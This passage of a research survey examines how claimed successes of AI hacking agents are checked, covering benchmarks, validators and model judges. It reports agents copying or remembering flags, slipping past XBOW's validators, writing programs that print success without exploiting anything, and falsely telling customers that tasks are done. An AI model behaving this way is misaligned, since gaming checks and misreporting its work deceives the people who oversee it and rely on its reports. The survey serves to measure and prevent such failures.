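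The 37.1% is not directly comparable with the 1.6%, because Kouremetis and colleagues count any pass in which the agent tried a prohibited shortcut, whether or not the shortcut supplied the answer. Subtracting all of these passes would underrate some models. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, only eight of them without signs of cheating. When the researchers told it to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed 20, all without such signs. Since only three challenges remained, it must have solved at least eight of the 11 it had earlier passed with signs of cheating.

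Even those 20 passes could include remembered answers. The researchers looked for web searches and attempts to read the test's own files, but memory is harder to detect. If a model remembers how to solve a challenge and then carries out the attack, it has still broken in, but its success is weaker evidence of how it would do against an unfamiliar system.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recall flags by giving them a challenge's description without its files and asking for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, which is consistent with two out of 27. No model produced an exact flag from NYU CTF, a harder collection. The researchers also renamed or reworded challenges that a model had already solved. Success rates fell by at most five percentage points on picoCTF but by 7.7 to 30 points on NYU CTF. Some of that drop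 may be chance, since they selected challenges that each model had solved once, and a model can fail an unchanged challenge on a second try.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of the older NYU CTF challenges but only 6.3% of those in live contests, where no solutions were available yet. The agents could have remembered published solutions, but the live contests could also have been harder. The evidence that agents looked up answers is stronger. Adding web search to an agent raised its success rate on NYU CTF from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 63 cases in which it copied a flag. In one, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the answers.

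These problems affect some published scores more than others. AISI says its staff manually review transcripts before publishing results. But Kouremetis and colleagues found that none of the four AI companies that covered hacking tests in their technical reports said they had checked the results for cheating, so readers can't tell how much to discount those scores.

### Requiring evidence of an attack

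The remedy is to count an attempt as successful only if the agent submits the correct flag and the log shows an exploit that led to it. Both cases above would have failed this test. Generating a new flag for each run makes the rule easier to apply, because a model can't remember or look up a string that didn't exist before the run.

*Mako* (2026), which describes a web-hacking agent, uses a random flag for every build and requires the flag to appear in a tool's raw output, so the agent's own report of success is not enough. The flag must be random because an agent could otherwise remember it and have a tool print it.

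Neither rule helps if the test exposes the flag by mistake. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. To rule out that kind of success, a person or another model must examine what the agent did.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) generates a new flag for each target and then uses AI judges to check whether the agent exploited the assigned vulnerability. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes. In the other 90 cases, the break-in was real, since the agent had run code that it should not have been able to run, but it had used a route other than the assigned vulnerability. That difference matters to an owner who wants to know how dangerous the assigned vulnerability is.

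The judges were reliable on this narrower question. One judge matched human verdicts on all 58 attempts compared, and the other matched 56. The two disagreed on 19 of 313 later attempts (about 6%), which human reviewers then settled. This check depends on the two judges not making the same mistake.

### Looking for a cheaper sign

Reconstructing every attempt takes work, so *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* also tests whether simpler features can identify unsupported flags, and finds that they mostly can't. One detector uses keywords to classify the command that first produced the flag. It raised an alarm on 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the genuine solves. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unsupported flags caught, was 0.28 out of 1. The command alone is not enough to tell the two apart, because the same command may be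 part of a careful analysis or may happen to reveal an exposed flag.

Features that summarized whole runs were little better at separating unsupported runs from genuine ones. The AUC is the probability that a feature ranks a randomly chosen unsupported run above a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Features based on the mix of tools scored between 0.491 and 0.586, and the best feature of any kind reached 0.617.

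Some differences between the groups were still large. Agents wrote a script to solve the challenge in 35.7% of genuine solves but 12.2% of unsupported recoveries. They entered a reporting phase in 1.8% of genuine solves and 24.8% of unsupported recoveries, and the gap in reporting mostly remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same challenge.

The reporting phase may be a more useful sign than the low AUC suggests. The detector's F1 score fits the other figures only if "unsupported" here includes the derived flags, for a total of 286 runs. Then about 71 of these runs and 14 of the genuine solves contained a reporting phase, so about five in six runs with a reporting phase would be unsupported. A reviewer could use it to decide which logs to read first, but it would miss three-quarters of the unsupported runs, and nobody has tested it on a different scaffold.

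## ATOBench: agents tested on misleading responses

An agent can carry out a working attack, read the server's reply correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the reply is misleading. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how penetration-testing agents handle this by rewriting some of a vulnerable server's replies before the agents saw them.

### How the test works

The target was Juice Shop, an online shop that the security organisation OWASP built with deliberate flaws for training. The agents reached it through a proxy, a program that passes requests and replies back and forth. Chen and colleagues ran every test as a pair. In the clean run, the proxy passed on all replies unchanged. In the altered run, it let the shop carry out the agent's request and then rewrote certain replies on the way back. The flaw was still there and the attack still worked, but the agent saw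 something else. The rule was

$$o_t^{\text{vis}} = \begin{cases} g(a_t, o_t) & \text{if } q(a_t, o_t) = 1 \text{ and } d(k_t) = 1 \\ o_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action, $o_t$ the real reply and $o_t^{\text{vis}}$ the reply the agent sees. The selector $q$ picks out eligible replies and $g$ rewrites them. The dose $d$ determines how many to rewrite, using a running count $k_t$ of eligible replies.

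Chen and colleagues applied this to three flaws:

- **SQL injection**, in which an attacker enters text that the database runs as part of a command. If the attack logged the agent in as an administrator, the agent saw an error about an invalid email or password. If it attacked the product search, it saw an empty list. The proxy rewrote every eligible reply.
- **Access to another customer's basket.** The agent could use one test account to read the basket of another. The proxy showed it the first account's own basket, with nothing in it, but only for the first two attempts.
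- **A password hash in the login token**, the signed text that a browser presents after login to show who the user is. The proxy removed the hash from one token and signed it again so that it still worked.

In each altered run, the agent could still discover the truth. In the basket and token tests, it could try again until the misleading responses ran out. In the SQL injection test, it had to write the attack in a different encoding that the proxy didn't recognise but the shop could decode.

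The researchers warned the agents that content from the target might be "intentionally deceptive" and that nothing the target stated could establish or rule out a finding by itself. A finding counted as verified only with concrete, reproducible evidence, and the agents had to list suspected and rejected findings separately. The researchers did not tell the agents which replies the proxy would change.

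Five models took part: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and four from Chinese companies (Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). All used Claude Code as their scaffold. Each model attempted each flaw in 15 pairs of runs, making 225 pairs, or 450 runs, in total. Runs were limited to 40 tool calls and 40 minutes for the SQL injection and token flaws, and to 70 calls and 50 minutes for the basket flaw.

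The proxy logged both the real reply and the one it showed the agent. Software then traced what happened after the first eligible reply, including the agent's later actions, any evidence it recovered, its decision to stop and the claims in its report. Two AI judges, who did not know which runs were altered, decided whether each report confirmed the flaw and whether the log supported the report. The judges agreed on 416 of the 450 reports. Both ran on GLM-5.2, one of the models tested, but a human expert also checked every report.

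### What the altered replies did

A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained direct evidence of the flaw and reported it as confirmed, and the log supported the claim.

| Flaw | Replies altered | Successes in clean runs | Successes in altered runs | Clean successes repeated in the altered run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's basket | First two | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 75 (40%) | 13 of 21 |
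| Password hash in token | First one | 63 of 75 (84%) | 44 of 75 (59%) | 38 of 48 |
| SQL injection | All | 33 of 75 (44%) | 0 of 75 | 0 of 22 |

The last column covers pairs in which the agent succeeded in the clean run, received an altered reply in the other run, and left a record clear enough to classify.

The eight basket losses may be due largely to chance rather than the altered replies, because an agent that succeeds in 45% of clean runs would often fail on a second clean attempt. The drop in the token test is larger, and 15 of the 19 lost successes came from GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max.

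The zero for SQL injection is striking because each of the five models had found the flaw in at least four of its 15 clean runs. But the proxy never stopped altering these replies, whereas it soon stopped in the other two tests. Chen and colleagues present the three tests as three kinds of evidence. Because the tests also differed in how long the alteration lasted, comparing them can't show whether the kind of evidence or the duration mattered more.

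In the median SQL injection pair, the agent took 14 more actions in the altered run than in the clean one, so lack of effort does not explain the failures. Chen and colleagues counted 19 altered runs in which the agent tried a different family of attack, another vulnerable page or an independent cross-check, and none recovered any proof.

All three alterations hid a real flaw, so the expected mistake was to miss it. Chen and colleagues do not give an overall count of reports that dismissed the flaw or confirmed it without support. The nearest figures come from a separate experiment that gave Kimi-K2.6 twice the usual time to look for SQL injection. It confirmed the flaw in 16 of 18 clean runs and in none of the 18 altered ones. The judges marked 14 of the altered reports "no" and four "uncertain". A "no" could mean that the report rejected the flaw, listed it as only suspected or left it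 out, so the 14 were not all explicit dismissals.

Unsupported confirmations seem to have been less common. None appeared in those 18 altered reports or in the 48 altered token runs in the table. Ten of the 48 runs no longer succeeded. Nine of them left the matter unresolved, and in the other the agent found the evidence but didn't report it.

In the altered runs of the basket test, agents succeeded more often when they followed up the ownership information they had received with a further relevant test. They did so in 39 of the 75 runs and succeeded in 22 of those (56%), compared with eight of the other 36 (22%). These percentages, calculated from the published counts, probably exaggerate the benefit of following up, because the 36 may include runs in which the agent never got as far as testing the baskets.

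### One run from the first altered reply to the report

Chen and colleagues describe two SQL injection runs by Qwen3.7-Max. In the clean run, the agent's ninth request logged it in as an administrator. It later repeated the login and independently confirmed the flaw by using a different injection to extract email addresses and password hashes. It stopped after 63 requests and reported the flaw with good evidence.

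The altered run went differently:

1. At request 8, the agent tested the product search. The proxy replaced the result with an empty list.
2. Up to request 20, it rewrote the injection in several styles and sent them to the same search page. Every reply was empty. Its written reasoning kept looking for syntax that would work.
3. Between requests 33 and 53, more searches came back empty. The agent also tried the login page twice and saw the error about an invalid email or password each time.
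4. It stopped after 85 requests. Its report listed SQL injection as verified, citing what the search had returned for a percent sign.

For most of the run, the agent repeated the same test with different wording. Moving to the login page was a sensible attempt to get independent evidence, since that page gave a different kind of reply, but the proxy was rewriting those replies too. The agent had no proof from either page but still reported what it had suspected from the start. A percent sign is normally a wildcard that matches any text in database searches, so a search that responds to it may be working as designed.

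The claim was still true, because Juice Shop does have this flaw. A reviewer who attacked the shop directly would have confirmed it, but one who followed the report's steps would probably have rejected it. The report reached the right conclusion without evidence, as when an agent submits a correct flag without carrying out an attack. Juice Shop's flaws are widely documented, so the model may have expected an SQL injection before it sent any requests.

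The same model did better in a run where the proxy altered a basket response. It asked for the second account's basket, number 7, and received basket 6, which belonged to the account it was using. In its notes, it first called the result critical, then observed that this was the "same basket 6 data" and might be a protection mechanism. It then asked for a different customer's basket, which the proxy did not alter, and got proof that it could read another customer's basket.

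The agent could recover here because the reply contradicted the request. The SQL injection run had no such contradiction, because a secure shop would also return an empty list and a failed login.

### Repeated and independent evidence

A little probability shows why all those extra requests were worth so little. Let $c$ be the chance that something hides every successful attack from the agent, and let $f$ be the chance that one attempt on a vulnerable target fails for an ordinary reason, such as wrong syntax. If ordinary failures are independent of each other, then

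$$P(n \text{ apparent failures} \mid \text{flaw}) = c + (1-c)f^n$$

Suppose that $c$ is 10%, $f$ is 20% and the agent initially puts the probability of a flaw at 50% (all invented figures). On a target without the flaw, every attempt fails. One failure lowers the probability to 22%, and two lower it to 12%. It is 9.1% after five failures and still 9.1% after 20. By then almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the replies can be trusted, and further attempts can't reduce it.

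If a second route to the target had its own independent 10% chance of hiding the attack, the chance that both routes hid it would be about 1%. Qwen3.7-Max took the login page for an independent route, but the same proxy controlled both pages.

The same reasoning applies to apparent successes, such as the failed login that ARTEMIS mistook for a successful one. Two tests are independent only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, and an agent often can't tell what its tests have in common. A professional tester can at least ask the owner to look at the server's records. A check that runs outside the agent but receives the same rewritten replies would have the same problem.

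Thorough checking also uses up the budget. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, added harmless decoys resembling real vulnerabilities to source code. Verifying a flaw takes agents much more effort than guessing at one, so the decoys used up effort and the agents found 38.7 to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities. Warning an agent about the decoys helped only partly, as it still found 37.2% fewer than a similarly warned agent working on code without them.

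### Evidence planted to deceive

ATOBench can't show how often an agent reports a planted falsehood, because its proxy only hid flaws. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. They defended web applications with fake pages and secrets, and sent any client that interacted with them to an isolated copy of the application. The attacker was ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is an open-source scaffold that criminals and spies were already using in real intrusions.

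ARTEX attempted 120 tasks, of which 110 produced valid runs. It reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of those runs (27%), even though Roh and colleagues had told it to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts. In five of the 30, its report correctly labelled another item as a decoy but still presented the planted secret as genuine. The true number may be higher than 30 because the software checked only one value per run.

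In these false findings, the secret really was in the target's output, and the agent neither invented nor misread it. Searching the log or repeating the attack would therefore not expose the error. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX had a working exploit, but it worked on the copy while the real application stayed intact. All the attacker's later requests also went to the copy, so repeating the exploit could have appeared to confirm the supposed break-in.

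An external check limits the damage. In Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), *AgentLSD*, the agents solved web-hacking challenges that contained fake flags, misleading hints and decoy pages. A separate service checked the flags, so a fake one could waste time but could not count as a success. Nobody told these agents to expect deception. Three models received the full set of traps:

| Model | Runs that followed a decoy | Success rate after following one | Success rate otherwise |
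|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

DeepSeek-V4 Flash followed decoys most often, but this did not hurt its performance. GPT-OSS 120B spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with about four for the other two models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that leaving a decoy quickly matters more than avoiding it. The figures are consistent with that conclusion. However, agents that are already stuck may also be more likely to try a decoy, which would make decoys look more harmful than they are.

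Decoys are less effective when the real evidence remains available. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) put a deceptive page beside an unchanged vulnerable one. Agents still broke in through the real flaw in 38 of 48 runs, down from 46 without the decoy. Two of the eight agents tested accounted for six of the eight lost successes.

### How common misleading replies are

The proxy in ATOBench is an extreme case because it detected and consistently suppressed the evidence of one particular flaw, while the rest of the shop behaved normally. Chen and colleagues also used only one application and one scaffold, and larger budgets might have given the agents time to find the encoding that worked. The zero success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often agents miss SQL injection on ordinary websites.

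However, misleading replies are common on at least some parts of the internet. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), Yaben, Elzer and colleagues scanned the internet for exposed medical-imaging servers in January 2026. Filtering out decoys, monitoring systems and machines that gave malformed replies cut the apparent number of servers by 39%. *Time-to-Lie* (2024) gives a lower figure for industrial control equipment, though the figure excludes addresses on which two detection methods disagreed. Of the 3,176 addresses on which they agreed, 365 (11%) were decoys.

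Defenders are also adding more decoys. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre planned to put at least 5,000 on the UK internet, and that 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise that they use such tools. Most of these decoys are separate machines, so an agent is more likely to waste time on a fake server than to get altered replies from a real application, as agents did in ATOBench.

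Agents can recognise some decoys when told what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an agent called Rouxii identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt described their telltale signs, and in 19% without that description. A general warning is less useful and may hinder progress. *Rouxii* (2026) cites an experiment with 130 professional human attackers, in which those told that deception might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. Chen and colleagues gave their warning in both the clean and the altered runs, so their results can't show whether it helped. A list of known decoys would not have exposed the proxy, since the shop behind it was real.

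## Automatic exploit checks: XBOW's validators and PoC-Gym

The agents in ATOBench had to decide from the target's replies whether their own attacks had worked. XBOW leaves that decision to ordinary code with no AI in it. The agent must submit evidence of a set kind, and the code replays it and measures the effect. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW's hacking agents, described this method in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. XBOW sells those agents, so it had a commercial reason to promise "zero false positives".

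### Why rare flaws produce false alarms

An agent that can run commands and see the results can still report false findings. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of an agent that seemed to have read a server's password file but, because of a quoting mistake in its command, had read the one on its own machine.

He explains the wider problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The chance that somebody who tests positive is ill is

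$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 1\%$$

In a population of a million, 100 people are ill. A test is positive for 99 of them and for 9,999 healthy people. For nine in ten positive results to be correct, the test could give a false positive for only about one healthy person in 91,000.

Vulnerabilities are rare too, so a model that is usually right about whether software is safe can still produce mostly false findings. The 1% is only an illustration. Agents don't choose where to test at random, and about two-thirds of the findings they reported on the university network were valid.

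### Measuring a delay

Dolan-Gavitt's main example is SQL injection. Suppose an agent claims to have found this flaw on a shop's search page:

1. XBOW's code asks the agent for two requests. One should make the database pause for one second before answering, and the other for five seconds.
2. The agent writes the requests. If the page expects its input in an unusual encoding, the agent can adapt them, which a traditional scanner with fixed requests may fail to do.
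3. The code sends both requests itself and times the replies.
4. If the second reply takes about four seconds longer than the first, the code accepts the finding.

Let $b$ be the page's normal response time and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the random variation in each reply. On a vulnerable page, the difference between the two times is

$$(b + 5 + e_2) - (b + 1 + e_1) = 4 + (e_2 - e_1)$$

The normal response time cancels out. A page that usually answers in 0.3 seconds would take 1.3 and 5.3 seconds if it had the flaw, and 0.3 seconds both times if it didn't. An overloaded but safe server might take six seconds each time. That could cause a false positive in a check that used only one request, but the difference between the two response times would still be close to zero.

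A sudden slowdown during the second request could still look like the flaw, but repeating the measurement makes this less likely. If a safe server showed a four-second gap by chance in one pair of requests out of 100, three pairs in a row would show it once in a million times, provided the slowdowns were unrelated. They would be related if the server were overloaded all afternoon.

The agent's report does not affect this decision, but the agent still chooses the requests. It could send the first to a fast page and the second to one that always takes five seconds. A validator should therefore check that the two requests differ only in the delay, or set the delays itself after the agent has shown where in the request they go.

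### Strict and lenient checks

A validator can also reject real vulnerabilities. Dolan-Gavitt illustrates this with flaws that let an outsider read files on a server. A lenient check requires the agent to supply a request that returns the server's password file. A strict one requires a program that takes any file name and returns that file from the server.

The lenient check can accept a fake because password files on Linux servers look much alike. A documentation page might include a sample one, and a decoy server might return one to every visitor. A strict validator can specify a file whose contents the agent could not have guessed. But it would also reject some real flaws, either because they expose only one folder or one type of file, or because the agent could not write a general program to exploit them.

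The valid rate would not reveal these losses, and neither does the phrase "zero false positives".

### How agents got past the validators

XBOW's validator for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in other visitors' browsers, opens the agent's link in an automated browser. It checks that a particular message pops up and that the page belongs to the target. Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways in which agents got past it:

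- XBOW had forgotten to check what kind of link the agent supplied. One agent submitted a link that was itself a piece of code, so the message appeared without any flaw in the target.
- XBOW had switched off the browser rule that keeps one website from interfering with another. An agent found that it could rewrite the browser's history.
- To get around firewalls that block pop-ups, XBOW had also accepted a message in the browser's developer log, and an agent exploited this looser rule.

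In each case the check ran outside the agent and still approved a false finding, because its designers had not thought of every way to produce the effect it tested for. Designers can fix these mistakes, but they can't be sure they have found them all. XBOW's *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, a summary of a later podcast, still describes models that try to deceive their validators.

Planted secrets, which work like random flags, are harder to cheat. XBOW can put one in a file or database, or on an internal web server. An agent may still reach it without finding a flaw. When XBOW tested packaged software this way, it had to change the default passwords first, because otherwise many agents "solved" the task by logging in as the administrator.

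### Testing the phrase "zero false positives"

The packaged software came from Docker Hub, a public library with about 25 million entries. XBOW selected the ones that looked like realistic web applications, planted secrets in them and attacked each one 100 times for each of several types of flaw. It had reported 174 vulnerabilities by the time of the talk, with a backlog of about 650 more. Of those reported, 22 had a CVE number, which is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, and 154 were waiting for one. (These add up to 176, so one of the figures is slightly off.)

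The numbers show that validators make large-scale searches practical, but the totals are for reports sent, not reports that the software's maintainers agreed with. Most of the reports also involved types of flaw that are easy to measure. Just over half were cross-site scripting, and only one (0.6%) was SQL injection.

Whether a validator can settle a claim depends on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Effect that code can measure | What code can't settle |
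|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The database pauses as requested or reveals a planted secret | Little, if the test excludes slow servers |
| Cross-site scripting | A chosen message appears on the target's page | Little, if the test excludes the tricks above |
| Redirect to an outside site | A link to the target ends at a chosen outside address | Whether the owner wants to allow this |
| Reading files | The server returns a chosen or planted file | Whether the owner meant to share it |
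| Access to another user's data | The server returns the data | Whether this user may see it |
| Business logic, such as using a discount twice | Often only that the application accepted the request | Whether the owner's rules forbid it |

Dolan-Gavitt concedes that an agent can pass the file-reading test by using a product as intended, since many home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a similar case, a command-line tool designed to run whatever script the user supplies, so getting it to run a command proves very little.

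The fifth row describes an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), the flaw behind the shopping-basket test in ATOBench. XBOW's *What Is Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)* (2026) describes it as a gap between what an application accepts and what it should allow. A server that shows one user's order to another is leaking data in a shop but may be working correctly in an office where colleagues share orders, even though the replies could be identical.

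A person can partly solve this by planting a secret where a given user should not be able to see it. XBOW did this with Redmine, a project-management program, and its agent found a real way around the access rules. The check was automatic only because a person had already decided what should be private. It also works only for flaws that expose information, so it would not catch one that lets a customer use a discount twice.

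Even for the measurable types, "zero" is too strong. XBOW can't plant a secret on a company's server without its cooperation, so in those cases it uses rules of thumb to check for file reading, SQL injection and some other flaws. Dolan-Gavitt's slides describe these checks as having "somewhat higher" false positives.

XBOW's product documentation separates "validated" findings, which it says contain no false positives, from "informational" ones that the agent could not exploit. This labelling is sensible, and a customer who reads both lists will know which to check first. But the promise of no false positives covers only the validated findings, which makes it easier to keep.

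XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* offers a better test, because outsiders judged the results. XBOW entered its agent on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, and submitted nearly 1,060 findings. The outcomes it lists add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the organisation | 130 |
| Acknowledged, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
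| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Of the 886 reports with a decision, organisations resolved or acknowledged 433 (49%). Counting duplicates as real raises the share to 72%, and excluding them raises it to 64%. XBOW writes that program owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue, which contradicts its own counts.

The share of invented findings could be well below a third. XBOW explains that many of the "informative" reports went to organisations whose rules excluded that type of flaw or flaws in other companies' software, so the reported flaws may well have been real. The reports marked "not applicable" are more likely to include false findings, and XBOW's staff withdrew most of the 36 themselves.

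The results also don't show how the validators performed on their own, because XBOW's security team still reviewed the findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Some of the validators used a language model, so the automatic checks weren't all done by code.

### PoC-Gym: the model writes the exploit and the test

A validator loses most of its value if the agent can write it. In *PoC-Gym* (February 2026), Gezgin, Das and colleagues gave three models 20 known vulnerabilities in Java programs and asked for a proof of concept for each. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and smaller gpt-oss-20b, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

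A model first turned each vulnerability's description into a goal, such as using the flaw to create a certain file, and a check, such as looking for that file. The agent then received the full source code and wrote one program to carry out the attack, perform the check and print a success marker. Its instructions were not to print the marker without checking. If the program failed, the agent got feedback and could try again, up to ten times.

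In most runs, the agent also received a trace, a suggested route through the code from the attacker's input to a dangerous operation, called the sink. The software then accepted a program $\pi$ if

$$\text{accepted}(\pi) = \mathbb{1}\left[\,c = 0 \;\wedge\; \text{marker} \in s \;\wedge\; \text{sink} \in \tau\,\right]$$

Here $c$ is the exit code (zero when a program ends normally), $s$ is what the program printed, and $\tau$ is the trace, a record of which lines ran. In runs without a trace, the software dropped the last condition, so a program could pass by ending normally and printing the marker.

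Afterwards, Gezgin and colleagues looked in the record for the part of the code that contained the flaw. They knew where it was because the developers had already fixed it. The counts below come from their totals and percentages:

| Setting | Runs | Accepted by the software | Reached the flaw | Accepted without reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a trace | 60 | 52 | 22 | 30 (58%) |
| With a trace | 278 | 64 | 43 | 21 (33%) |
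| Total | 338 | 116 | 65 | 51 (44%) |

So 44% of the apparent successes never reached the vulnerable code. The share was lower with a trace, but the trace changed both the agent's instructions and the conditions for acceptance, so either change could explain the difference.

Two of the failures involve CVE-2021-30181, a vulnerability in Apache Dubbo, a framework that lets programs on different machines call each other. The attack should make Dubbo run the attacker's code while it processes routing rules.

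One agent's program contained its own imitation of the component that runs scripts, with fixed answers. The program executed its code in this imitation instead of in Dubbo's routing code, so the success marker appeared without the program exploiting Dubbo's flaw. Gezgin and colleagues call this a "hardcoded" failure because the agent wrote the expected outcome into the program.

The other program attempted an attack on Dubbo's routing code and looked for a test file that a successful attack would have created. If the file existed, the program printed a success message and stopped, but if the file was missing or the attack caused an error, it continued to its last line, which also printed a success message. According to a comment above that line, reaching this point was enough to count as a demonstration. Gezgin and colleagues call this "bad validation".

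Five of the six combinations of model and setting produced an accepted program for this vulnerability, and three of those five programs reached the flaw.

Some agents simulated the flaw by writing their own vulnerable code and attacking that. Another agent created the expected file through a legitimate function that any user of the software could call. A separate validator that looked only for the file would also have accepted this result, just as a file-reading test can report a storage device's normal behaviour as a flaw.

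False successes may also take fewer attempts and cost less. In Claude Sonnet 4's runs without a trace, the eight accepted programs that reached the flaw took an average of 5.5 attempts and cost $2.23, while the nine that did not took 3.6 attempts and cost $1.26. The samples are small and the vulnerabilities differ in difficulty, so this could be chance. But an agent that stops at the first accepted result also stops working on the real attack once an easier program has passed.

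The stricter check also has a weakness, because a program can reach vulnerable code without exploiting it. Gezgin and colleagues publish part of the log of a supposedly successful SQL injection, in which the agent's program builds a database command, prints what the vulnerable command "would be", searches its own text for the malicious words and reports success. The published part doesn't show a database running the command. Since 65 programs reached the flaw, at most 65 demonstrated an exploit.

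Running each program on the repaired version of the software would be a useful extra test. A real exploit should fail there, but both of the bad Dubbo programs should still report success, which would expose them. Like the check that Gezgin and colleagues used, this test works only for flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. XBOW's validators have to work on flaws that nobody knew about, which is harder.

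### A second model as judge

When code can't measure the effect, developers often ask another model to judge. XBOW (2026) does this for IDOR flaws, which it says no fixed test can settle. At first, its validator listed arguments for and against calling a finding a vulnerability, then decided. Writing for XBOW in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, Ciccone (2026) says that most of the company's checks are still deterministic, but that it compares complex business-logic findings with a generated description of the threats to the application. If that description misstates what the owner wants to keep private, the validator will repeat the mistake.

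Agents' findings need some kind of check. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* reports that 78% of Claude's IDOR findings in the company's first study were false. Semgrep sells security software, and the study used older models, so the figure may not apply today.

The internet company Cloudflare has some agents try to disprove each finding, and then a fresh agent checks the remaining findings against the source code. The mechanical check in an early version of its system only confirmed that the findings file had the right format. The later version checks the line numbers and functions cited in each finding, but these can be correct even when the conclusion is wrong.

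*Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) describes a judge for hacking agents in more detail. When an attack appears to work, software first looks for signs of success in the output. It checks that the server refused access before the attack, and it ignores text from the agent that the server merely repeated. That last rule should have caught SickHackShark's test flag.

If the claim passes, a separate reviewer agent reads the attack code, the logs and the error messages. It can't change the code, and its prompt gives it the role of a merciless auditor. In Andreucci and Castiglione's example, the reviewer rejects a "200 OK" reply that another agent had taken for a successful login. ARTEMIS's triage module failed to catch the same mistake. The reviewer is more likely to catch it if the logs show what the server returned before the attack.

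Andreucci and Castiglione tested the system in eight scenarios. False claims in the first stage ranged from 0 to 50% of attempts, and the reviewer rejected all of them. If each scenario had the fewest attempts consistent with its percentage, there were about 27 false claims in total. A reviewer that missed 10% of false claims would still have a 6% chance of catching all 27, assuming the claims were independent. If the reviewer's own verdicts determined which claims counted as false, it would catch every false claim by definition.

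A reviewer can also avoid false findings by rejecting too much, so its record should include the real break-ins it rejected. This reviewer normally ran on the same model as the agent that repaired the attack code, so it could share that agent's blind spots even though it had a different role and different information.

### False success in other kinds of agents

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) contains the largest test of model judges covered here. The study examined agents that handled customer service or operated personal apps such as email and payments, not hacking agents. Advani defines a false success as a failed task that the agent presents as complete. For example, an airline agent might announce a refund that does not appear in the database.

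| Tasks | Failed runs examined | Share with a false success | Range by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 1,730 | 36% | 13–79% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 76% | 67–89% |

The rates across the two sets of tasks range from 13% to 89%, but the models and the methods of recording the agent's claim differed between the sets. For the personal apps, Advani also kept only runs in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 13%. Among the customer-service agents, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, and in its written reasoning it tended to justify the claim instead of checking the database.

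These are shares of failures, not of all tasks. The customer-service agents completed 8,146 tasks and falsely claimed to have completed 616 more. If they also reported every real success, about 7% of their claims of success were false. So a customer who is told that a refund is coming is usually right to believe it, even though the agents report many of their failures as successes.

The customer-service tasks cover airlines, shops and telecoms. In the first two, only the agent could change the records, and false successes made up 45 to 48% of the failures in Advani's results (the introduction gives 44 to 52%). In telecoms, a simulated customer could check the system's state independently, and the share was 3%.

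This result is consistent with an independent check discouraging false claims or correcting them before the task ended. But the 3% is based on 15 cases in one type of business, and telecom tasks differ from airline bookings in other ways. Advani calls the result an observation, not proof of a cause. It modestly supports XBOW's principle, though the agents were not attacking anything.

Advani tested five models as judges, using several sets of instructions, to see whether they could tell false successes from real ones. The best AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve it. The judges tended to accept confident claims. They were more likely to label a failed run as a failure when the agent admitted failing than when it claimed success.

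For the personal apps, the judges saw only the agent's sequence of actions, with no closing message that could mislead them, and the best AUC was 0.54. One version of the instructions included a reminder that an agent can't complete a task requiring a change if it only reads data. This helped GPT-4o but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse.

ExploitGym's judges almost always agreed with people, but their task was easier because a captured flag had already proved the break-in. Andreucci and Castiglione's reviewer also had logs of what the attack did. Both results suggest that a model may judge an attack well when other software has already collected good evidence, though neither sample is large enough to show that the error rate is low.

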